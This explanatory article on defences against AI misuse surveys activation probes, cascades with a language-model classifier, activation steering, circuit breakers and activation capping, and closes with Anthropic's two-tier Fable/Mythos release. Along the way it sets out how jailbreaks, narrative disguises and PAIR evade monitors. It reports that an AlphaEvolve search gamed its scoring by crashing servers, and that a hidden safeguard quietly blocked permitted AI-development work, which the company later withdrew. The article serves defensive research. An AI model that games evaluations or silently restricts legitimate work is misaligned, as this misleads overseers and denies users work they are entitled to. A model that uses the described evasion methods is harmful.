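An *attention probe* lets some tokens count for more than others. In the version that Kramár and colleagues used, a small neural network first converts each activation vector *xⱼ* into a shorter vector *yⱼ*. The probe then has several *heads*, each with two learned vectors. One, *qₕ*, determines how much each token counts, and the other, *vₕ*, determines how suspicious the token looks:

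score = Σ*ₕ* [ Σ*ⱼ* exp(*qₕ* · *yⱼ*) × (*vₕ* · *yⱼ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*qₕ* · *yⱼ*) ]

If one head gives each of the ten attack tokens about 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, the score for the 1,000-token prompt becomes

(10 × 20 × 6 − 990) / (10 × 20 + 990) ≈ 0.18

which is just high enough for a flag. But each of the other tokens still has some weight, and in a million-token prompt there are enough of them to bring the score back to almost exactly −1.

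*MultiMax*, one of the designs that Kramár and colleagues introduced, ignores all but the highest-scoring token for each head:

score = Σ*ₕ* max*ⱼ* (*vₕ* · *yⱼ*)

No amount of harmless text can dilute this score. But one odd token can cause a false alarm, and a long prompt is more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough by accident, the probe wrongly flags about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts but about 59% of 900,000-token prompts.

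The design the researchers selected for further tests, the *max of rolling means* attention probe, is a compromise. McKenzie and colleagues had used a simpler version without attention. For each head, the probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest:

*v̄ₜ* = Σ *αⱼvⱼ* / Σ *αⱼ*, with both sums running from *j* = *t* − 9 to *t*

score = max*ₜ* *v̄ₜ*

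Here *αⱼ* is token *j*'s attention weight and *vⱼ* is its suspicion score. The table compares single-head versions of the designs. The last column shows a harmless 1,000-token prompt in which one stray token scores +6 but gets no extra attention weight.

| Design | Attack among 1,000 tokens | Same attack among 1,000,000 tokens | Harmless prompt with a stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.93 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
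| Attention | 0.18 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| MultiMax | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Max of rolling means | 6 | 6 | −0.3 |

Only the last design gets all three right. It would perform worse if the stray token also got a high attention weight, because the weighted average for its window would be close to +6.

Each new token changes an attention probe's weights on all the earlier tokens, but Kramár and colleagues show that the software doesn't have to recompute them. For each head, it keeps running totals of the numerator and denominator in the probe's formula and adds one term to each when a new token arrives.

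The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to design probes. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best ones. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at one similar to MultiMax, which it had not been given. Late in the search, it added odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of its prompts included a request for crazy suggestions.

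### The test data and the error score

The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on nine kinds of input. No prompt appeared in both training and testing.

| Test input | Contents | Weight of an error | Kind used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Users' coding requests, with personal details removed | 50 | Yes |
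| Ordinary long prompts | Coding requests surrounded by public code, over 900,000 tokens on average | 50 | No |
| Harmless security questions | Past incidents, code reviews, security courses | 2 | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations | Several turns about security that never become malicious | 2 | Yes |
| Short attacks | Requests for help with an attack | 5 | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that start harmlessly and escalate | 5 | Yes |
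| Long attacks | A harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code | 5 | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by publicly known methods | 5 | No |
| Automated red-teaming | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro hid in a narrative | 5 | No |

The overall error is a weighted average of the nine error rates:

error = Σ *wᵢeᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The weights reflect how rare attacks are. The researchers used the same formula on separate data to choose each probe's threshold.

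Some of the test sets are small. The paper doesn't give the number of harmless security conversations, but every error rate reported for them is a multiple of 1/61, so there were probably only 61. The paper lists 1,718 prompts for long attacks, but the error rates suggest that only about 231 were used, apparently because the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training data.

### Long prompts

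The first two columns of numbers in the table show false alarms, and the next four show missed attacks. The "selected probe" is the max-of-rolling-means attention probe.

| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts | Security questions | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Automated red-teaming | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.5% | 11.41% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
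| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.07% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 7.04% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.76% | 4.70% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 5.17% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 1.23% | 6.71% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 14.09% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

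The results for long attacks closely match the arithmetic. The averaging probe missed almost all of them, and the attention probe missed most. (The paper says in one place that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but its results show the opposite.) MultiMax caught nearly all the attacks but flagged one in 13 ordinary long prompts. With 20 heads instead of 10, it flagged 82.14% of those prompts, presumably because each extra head is another way for a stray token to raise the score.

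The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts, although it was trained only on short inputs. If the test included 231 long attacks, the probe missed 7 of them, and its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%.

An attention probe can learn to handle long prompts if its training data includes them, and the one that Kramár and colleagues trained this way missed only 1.34% of long attacks. But the training cost 22 times as much. A single layer's activations for a million-token prompt would take about 16 gigabytes, assuming 8,192 activations per token, as in Llama-3.3-70B, and two bytes for each. The full set of activations doesn't fit in the memory of Google's processors, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. The extra cost matters most to developers who retrain probes often or train thousands of them, as in the AlphaEvolve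 search.

AlphaEvolve's best probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and had an overall error of 2.53%. It was trained only on short inputs, but AlphaEvolve's search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep, so the long-prompt test is slightly easier for it than for the selected probe.

Kramár and colleagues also tested the running average from Anthropic's 2025 study. It missed only 1.73% of long attacks but flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of the harmless security conversations. Anthropic's later probe may do better because its training included a step that smooths the scores, which this probe's training lacked. But the result shows that a method that works for questions about weapons and fairly short exchanges may work badly when programmers paste in whole codebases.

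To reduce the role of luck, the researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate data. When they simulated repeating this process, the selected probe reliably beat the older designs. It beat AlphaEvolve's probe 51% of the time, so there is no reason to prefer either on overall error.

### Whether probes beat a language model

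Parts of the paper overstate the probes' results. The introduction to the main comparison says that the selected probe, when used with the MultiMax formula, outperforms all the language models. But its overall error was 2.50%, higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), and lower only than that of Flash Lite, the smallest of the three (3.71%). In its standard form, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%.

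Those totals are uncertain. Applying the published weights to the nine published error rates gives different totals, 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Flash has the lowest error either way.

The ranking also depends on the weights. The researchers first gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the selected probe's error was then 0.88%, clearly better than Flash's 1.32%. They could adjust the probe's threshold to suit the weights, but Flash returned only a verdict, so its individual error rates stayed the same. The first weighting led to a higher threshold, at which the probe flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts, compared with about 0.7% in the final version. But it also missed 69.61% of the red-teaming prompts, and the researchers changed the weights because such misses were so common.

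A false alarm rate of 0.7% would be too high for blocking users. It would produce about 7,000 false alarms per million prompts, and it is 14 times the rate at which Anthropic's final system blocked traffic. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google's probe because the ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding, which is closer to the probe's subject than most of what people ask an assistant. A developer could also use a more accurate system to check flagged prompts before refusing anyone.

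The probe flagged about one in 15 harmless security questions, such as a student's question about how attackers got into Equifax, while Flash flagged one in seven. Flash was better at catching multi-turn attacks, perhaps because the probe's training data included only 41 of them.

The main argument for probes is their low cost. The paper estimates that they are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models, with only slightly higher overall error.

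### Disguised attacks

The probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash. Many of these jailbreaks alter a harmful prompt mechanically, for instance by adding a string of characters to the end. The main model may still identify the underlying request fairly easily, and if so, its activations would reflect that.

The probe did much worse against automated red-teaming. For each short attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a narrative in which the request was a natural part of the story. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these prompts, about twice Flash's 20.65%. A rewrite could make the request harmless, in which case the probe would be right to let it through but would appear to have missed an attack. To prevent this, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version without safety training gave to the original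 request.

These attacks also took little effort. The researchers had first built an attacker that got up to ten turns, with feedback after each on whether it had passed the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. It did no better than ten fresh first attempts, so they kept only the first attempt. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. In an early run, AlphaEvolve scored well by writing jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers, because the software counted a missing response as a success.

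If every attempt had the same independent 26% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 95% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others, and extra attempts don't help much with the hardest ones. Even so, a probe that judges each prompt separately will not stop a persistent attacker for long. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and suggest combining probes with measures that act on users, such as account review.

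### Sending the doubtful cases to Flash

The probe and Flash make different mistakes, so the researchers combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Flash classifies only the prompts with scores in between.

Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, always runs a second check after a high probe score before blocking anything. Google's version runs fewer checks, but it doesn't recheck harmless prompts that get very high scores.

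To set the two thresholds, the researchers started by sending every prompt to Flash. They then used the probe instead for prompts at the two ends of its range, where it was most confident. At each step, they switched prompts from the end where this added the least error per call to Flash avoided.

At the best setting, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper gives the share of cases it sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. It also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts cost the same, that would mean sending Flash only around 2% of cases, so this figure probably describes a different setting or reflects shorter prompts. By any of these figures, the cascade is much cheaper than running Flash on everything.

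The size of the improvement is less certain, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings. The researchers also chose the best thresholds from the test results, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it would on new prompts. Using the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than using Flash at every level of cost.

A developer with a fixed budget could switch at random between a cheaper and a more expensive pair of thresholds, but an attacker could then resend the same prompt until it met the more lenient pair. Kramár and colleagues prove that achieving the lowest error never requires such switching.

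### Unfamiliar inputs

Long prompts are one example of a more general weakness. A probe learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones, which may be the text's style or subject instead of its harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. Some got almost no answers right, far fewer than guessing would on a balanced test. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns.

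McKenzie and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, reporting an average AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar conversations. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks items. If the probe scored every item of a new kind 3 points higher than usual, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0 might flag nearly everything, which would sharply reduce accuracy.

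A developer can fix a misplaced threshold with a modest number of examples from the new source. If the probe has learned the wrong pattern, a new threshold won't help, and the developer has to retrain the probe on different data.

Most of the evidence for Google's special probe designs comes from one subject. Kramár and colleagues also tested them on Gemma 2, an open model, with standard classification tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. In these tasks the training and test data were alike, and a plain attention probe did as well as any other design. The rolling and MultiMax formulas therefore seem worth using mainly when the inputs in use are much longer than the training inputs or otherwise differ from them.

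The study covers only prompts, so it can't show how well these probes would detect an answer turning harmful halfway through. It also uses activations from only one layer, whereas Anthropic found that using all layers worked better. Because many error bars are large, the researchers don't recommend any single design.

### Probes at other developers

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently developed strikingly similar systems. Both found that combining a probe with a language model made fewer errors than using either alone. Their shared finding is stronger evidence than one company's result because they tested different models and kinds of misuse.

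Anthropic began to use probes against cyberattacks soon afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was monitoring Claude's internal activity in real time to flag possible misuse. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic developed six new cybersecurity probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6, and its updated enforcement may include blocking traffic it detects as malicious. OpenAI followed later in the year with the activation classifiers that feed its safety reasoner.

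Three of the largest developers now run probes in their products, but outsiders can't yet tell how well Google's perform in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues call the deployment successful but don't give error rates from live traffic, where the mix of prompts will differ from their test sets and change over time.

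## Changing a model's activations to prevent harmful answers

Steering gets the model itself to write a refusal or a harmless reply, whereas a developer who uses a probe still has to act on its score. Researchers have substantially reduced harmful answers with steering, but it usually makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks.

### Adding a refusal direction

To steer a model towards refusing, a developer first looks for a direction in its activations that goes with refusal. She runs the model on a set of harmful prompts, most of which it refuses, and on a set of harmless ones. She records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

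*r* = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

While the model runs, software adds a multiple of *r* to each activation vector *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

One way to change a model's activations is to add a direction to them, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength of the change. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding such a direction made chat models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it from their activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

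Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the average activation is (3, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so *r* = (2, 1). The score 2*x* + *y* measures how far an activation (*x*, *y*) lies along *r*. Suppose the model refuses whenever this score is above 6. With α = 0.4, steering adds (0.8, 0.4) to every activation, which raises every score by 2.

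| Prompt | Activation | Score before steering | Score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries use the euro? | (1, 1) | 3, answers | 5, answers |
| How did attackers get into Equifax? | (2, 1.5) | 5.5, answers | 7.5, refuses |
| A disguised request for help with an attack | (2, 1) | 5, answers | 7, refuses |

Steering makes the model refuse the attack, but also the student's question about Equifax. No value of α would block only the attack, because her question scores higher than the attack before steering. In this simplified model, adding the same vector to every prompt's activations has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold from 6 to 4.

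Steering in a fixed direction can also fail to produce activations typical of the desired behaviour. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a desired behaviour whose activations form two separate clusters. Their average lies between the clusters, so steering may push an activation into the gap, where it matches neither cluster.

Refusal seems to involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusing tasks the model can't do. But steering along any of them led to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Finding a better refusal direction may therefore help less than deciding when to steer.

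### Steering only suspicious prompts

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch. Their method, CAST, compares the activations with a *condition vector*, which represents a kind of prompt such as hate speech, and adds the refusal vector only if the two are similar enough:

*h*′ = *h* + *f* × α*v*

Here *v* is the refusal vector, and *f* is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity is essentially the cosine of the angle between the activation and the condition vector, so it depends on the activation's direction and not its length.

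Suppose the condition vector in the two-dimensional example is (1, 0). The cosine is 0.71 for the question about the euro, 0.80 for the one about Equifax and 0.89 for the attack. With a threshold of 0.85, the software steers the activations only for the attack. It leaves those for both harmless questions unchanged, and the student gets her answer.

Lee and colleagues built the refusal vector from 100 ordinary instructions combined with 100 openings typical of refusals or of compliance. They built the condition vector by comparing 4,050 harmful prompts with harmless ones. Using different examples for each vector makes sense because the model seems to represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions in its activations. *Minionese* (2026) describes research in which a jailbreak suppressed the refusal while the activations still indicated that the request was harmful.

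In one test, a small Qwen model with the refusal vector always on declined to name two countries that use the euro. When the vector was applied only if a condition was met, the model answered, but it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

The condition vector is in effect another probe, and it makes the same kinds of errors. When *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested CAST, accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell to 0% because the condition classified maths as harmful and the models refused to answer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), by contrast, found that the switch often stayed off, so toxic output fell only a little, especially in the smaller Gemma 2 model. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the check runs only while the model processes the prompt. This saves computation, but the switch can't respond if the answer later turns harmful.

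### Choosing what to change with a sparse autoencoder

A model represents far more concepts than an activation vector has numbers, so each number helps represent many of them. Adding a refusal vector may therefore affect things unrelated to refusal. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero for any one token, and can convert the list back into roughly the original vector. If each feature represents something fairly specific, a developer can change a few and leave the rest alone.

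Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used publicly available autoencoders with about 65,000 or 131,000 features. Their method, CC-Delta, chooses features as follows:

1. The model processes a harmful request alone, then the same request inside a jailbreak template.
2. Software averages each feature over the words of the request in both versions and subtracts one average from the other. It ignores the words of the template, so any difference comes from the template's effect on the request.
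3. It drops features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect the format of the templates.
4. A statistical test keeps the features that shift consistently in one direction, with a correction for the very large number of features tested.
5. Software ranks the remaining features by their median change divided by its spread, and the developer uses as many from the top as she wants.

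Steering then adds the average difference for each chosen feature, which mostly restores the activation that the jailbreak removed. In Llama, all 25 highest-ranked features were weaker inside the templates, and 19 were never active there.

The model doesn't need the autoencoder once the developer has chosen the features. Let *z* be the list of features for an activation *h*, and *d* the fixed change to it. The autoencoder loses some information, so the method adds back the difference between *h* and its reconstruction. Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, which cancels out,

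*h*′ = decode(*z* + *d*) + (*h* − decode(*z*)) = *h* + *Wd*

where *W* is the decoder's table of weights. *Wd* is the same vector for every token, so the developer can calculate it once. This takes under 0.08 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 for running the autoencoder each time. In use, then, CC-Delta is ordinary steering with a more carefully chosen vector. It has no condition, and changes every token of every request except for formatting markers.

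### What it stopped and what it cost

Assogba and colleagues tested four open models with twelve jailbreak methods on 404 harmful requests. Some methods put the request inside a template, and others reword the request itself. CC-Delta had chosen its features using only five of the templates, applied to a separate set of requests.

The table gives each model's harmfulness and usefulness. Harmfulness is the average for the model's answers, from 0 to 100, according to two automated judges. (The paper reports safety, which is 100 minus harmfulness.) Usefulness is the average of the model's scores for general knowledge, following instructions and fluency. "Ordinary steering" uses the average difference between the activations themselves. For both kinds of steering, the researchers chose the setting that gave the least harmful answers without lowering any single usefulness score by more than 10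 points.

| Defence | Gemma 2 2B: harm, usefulness | Gemma 2 9B: harm, usefulness | Llama 3.1 8B: harm, usefulness | Qwen 2.5 7B: harm, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1, 74.2 | 43.8, 84.4 | 32.5, 84.2 | 46.7, 84.7 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 39.9, 74.8 | 36.2, 84.2 | 22.7, 84.2 | 35.9, 85.1 |
| Ordinary steering | 39.6, 70.5 | 29.9, 80.7 | 32.6, 84.2 | 42.7, 80.8 |
| CC-Delta | 36.7, 70.7 | 29.5, 80.5 | 25.9, 80.3 | 29.6, 79.5 |
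| Latent adversarial training | 8.7, 65.5 | 0.7, 60.8 | 0.2, 35.9 | 20.5, 83.1 |

CC-Delta lowered the harm score by between a fifth and just over a third. Instruction-following scores fell by 7 to 9 points, while general knowledge scores fell by less than 3. CC-Delta did much better than ordinary steering on Llama and Qwen, but the two methods were almost equal on the larger Gemma model.

CC-Delta compares less well with other defences. On Llama, reminding the model to behave responsibly reduced harm more than CC-Delta did, without making the model less useful. *Latent adversarial training* trains the model to stay safe while software disturbs its activations. On Qwen, it left the model both safer and more useful than CC-Delta did, though it used more training data. It also made the other three models much safer, but they lost more usefulness. The main advantage of steering here is that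 a developer can adjust its strength without retraining the model.

At full strength, CC-Delta reduces the harm score to about 1, but mainly because the model stops working properly. Its instruction-following drops by 40 to 57 points, and its answers to harmful requests become mostly unreadable.

The researchers also used PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites a request up to twenty times based on the target model's answers. The table shows harm scores under this attack for different limits on how far any one usefulness score was allowed to fall.

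| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, limit 10 points | CC-Delta, limit 25 points | Ordinary steering, limit 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.0 | 70.4 | 32.5 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.6 | 74.8 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.7 | 68.0 | 33.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.7 | 63.6 | 37.1 | 72.5 |

CC-Delta is clearly the better steering method here, but it makes a large difference only under the looser limit. PAIR is a general attack, so an attacker who designed prompts specifically to defeat the steering might succeed more often.

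Screening prompts with a moderator worked better than CC-Delta with the 10-point limit. OpenAI's moderation service reduced harm scores under PAIR to between 61 and 64, lower than CC-Delta achieved on any of the four models. On the other twelve attacks, the moderator left scores of 16 to 21. Assogba and colleagues assumed that the moderator had no effect on usefulness, so the comparison doesn't account for any harmless prompts it would have blocked. CC-Delta can reduce harm scores further than the moderator if the developer accepts a larger loss of usefulness, and the developer can also use both.

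### Why earlier attempts did worse

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a much worse trade-off in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They identified the features that were active when Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused one harmful request. They picked the feature that most reliably increased refusals and held it at a high value, 10 or 12, on every token.

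| Defence | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

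The model never refused a knowledge or maths question, so the lower scores mean steering made it worse at answering them. The safety instruction worked better against multi-turn attacks than steering at either strength, and it hardly affected these scores.

Assogba and colleagues think that earlier methods failed partly because they changed only a handful of features, whereas CC-Delta often needs tens or hundreds. How it selects them also matters. On Llama, comparing whole prompts instead of just the words of the request worsened the trade-off, as did leaving out the statistical test. Making both changes caused usefulness to collapse.

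Some of the improvement also comes from how they chose the steering strength. They looked for settings that kept the losses within a limit, while O'Brien and colleagues report two fixed values for one feature. The two studies also used different models and layers, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the selection method. The basic trade-off remains. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) used features to control what kind of question a model asked about a topic. This often worked better than an instruction in the prompt, but strong steering still made the questions less fluent.

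The chosen features explain surprisingly little about how jailbreaks work. The top feature in Llama responds to text about free speech law, which seems relevant, but others near the top respond to text about musicians and healthy drinks. Morise cites other research showing that features people can interpret do not always steer the model well.

### Circuit breakers

A developer can also train a model so that its activations change whenever it starts to write something harmful. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. It adds no computation when the model runs, because the training changes the model's weights.

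Training compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original. For harmful text, it penalises activations that still point the same way as before:

*L*(harmful) = max(0, cos(*h*(old), *h*(new)))

If the old activation was (3, 4) and the new one is the same, the cosine and the penalty are 1. If the new one is (4, −3), at a right angle to the old, the penalty is 0. Turning it further earns nothing, because the formula counts negative cosines as 0. For harmless text, training penalises any movement at all:

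*L*(harmless) = ‖*h*(old) − *h*(new)‖

Moving a harmless activation from (3, 4) to (3, 3) therefore gives a loss of 1. The total loss is a weighted sum of this loss and the loss for changing the harmful activations. At the start of training, all the weight is on changing the harmful activations, and it gradually shifts until the two terms have equal weights.

A model that refuses harmful requests produces few harmful activations to train on. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many of the examples, so that the model processed only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to Llama's harmless set so that training would preserve them.

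In their own tests, the average success rate across nine kinds of attack and one test without an attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Scores on general benchmarks barely fell.

Assogba and colleagues got mixed results when they trained four newer models in the same way. Harm scores fell to between 13 and 17 on the two Gemma models and Qwen, but only from 32.5 to 25.7 on Llama. Fluency fell almost to zero on every model except Llama, but they measured it on answers to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are supposed to interrupt the model. The drop in how well some models followed ordinary instructions is more worrying. The larger Gemma lost 46 points and the smaller 19, though Qwen lost only 3 and Llama none. The researchers had to choose new training settings for these models, and different settings might have worked better.

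### Keeping a model close to its usual character

Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who would help with the request. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates its normal behaviour from such roles. They had three open models answer 240 questions as themselves and in each of 275 roles, including consultant, pirate and ghost. This direction, the Assistant Axis, is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average for the roles.

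Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum for how far an activation must lie along this axis:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum value along it. If *v* = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (3, 1) has a value of 3 along the axis, so it stays the same. The activation (0.5, 3) falls short by 1.5, so the formula moves it to (2, 3). Unlike CAST, which switches steering on or off, capping adds only the missing amount.

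Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their recorded answers, which is close to the model's average when it answers normally. Capping therefore probably adjusts many ordinary answers too, but only slightly. They applied it at every token in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a role, without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a 60% cut. The researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of test, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new prompts.

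Capping doesn't always produce a refusal. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who arranged insider trading. With capping, it kept the role but suggested legal alternatives or declined the harmful requests.

The axis measures distance from the normal character, not harm. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the normal one, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. A model may also stay close to its normal character throughout when someone asks for dangerous help in plain technical language, and capping would then do little to prevent harmful answers.

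The minimum also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums set for English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's normal answers in another language fall below the English minimum, capping changes them needlessly. If they lie well above it, capping may have no effect until the model has moved far from its usual behaviour.

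### Which behaviours steering changes reliably

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared this with telling the model to show them. A language model scored how clearly the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Steering | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
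| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception or flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering produced general tendencies about as well as an instruction did, but it was much worse at producing characters that require particular knowledge. Refusal wasn't one of the 50 behaviours, though it seems closer to a general tendency than to such a character. Capping also avoids the harder task of giving a model a new character, because it returns the model to its usual one.

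Steered answers were often irrelevant to the question. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and 78.6 or more with instructions, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages appear to include steering that was far too strong, so a developer who tuned the strength would probably lose less relevance and coherence. She would have to find the right strength by testing, because the distance between the two sets of activations didn't predict how well steering would work. Having more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed, at least for one behaviour that Bas and Novak examined closely.

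### Public products and open models

None of these studies reports that a named developer uses steering against misuse in a public product. Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, describe putting activation capping into production as an open challenge. Developers have good reasons to prefer probes for now. A false alarm from a probe affects one request, and a second classifier can overrule it, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Unconditional steering changes every answer, and conditional steering needs a reliable detector, which the developer could use to block the request anyway.

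Anyone who holds a model's weights can reverse all of these changes. A developer who publishes the weights therefore can't rely on steering, capping or circuit breakers to stop a determined person running the model on their own computer. These methods can still help when an organisation hosts an open model for other people. For example, a school could steer the model on its own servers, and pupils who only send and receive text couldn't turn the steering off.

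## Releasing one model with two levels of safeguards

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began offering a model to the public with strict safeguards, and to vetted organisations with some of those safeguards removed. Both companies had trained models that were good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to give attackers serious help, but the people who repair those flaws need the same skill.

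### What separates Fable from Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. When it enlarged the programme in early June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and said its safeguards were now ready.

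Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release covers both Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because they are the same underlying model. They differ in the classifiers around it, which extend Anthropic's earlier classifiers to more subjects. The launch announcement lists these subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. The cybersecurity classifiers cover *exploits* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and other offensive work, such as scouting a network. In biology and chemistry, older Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but Fable 5 at first blocked most requests.

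When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the software notifies the user. Companies that build on the model through Anthropic's API have to set up this fallback themselves, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current version.

Anthropic can lift the safeguards one subject at a time. Glasswing members received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a version for selected biologists that keeps the cyber safeguards but removes the biology and chemistry ones.

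Anthropic also keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days by default to look for attacks spread over many requests. For businesses that object, it is building an alternative that keeps the data in the customer's cloud storage and still runs automated monitoring. By default, the customer's staff would do any human review. Their review could help if an employee misuses the account or someone steals it, but presumably much less if the customer is the attacker.

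### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, invisible to users, that limited its help with developing advanced language models. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's reason, a concern about speeding up AI development as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, the company apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible.

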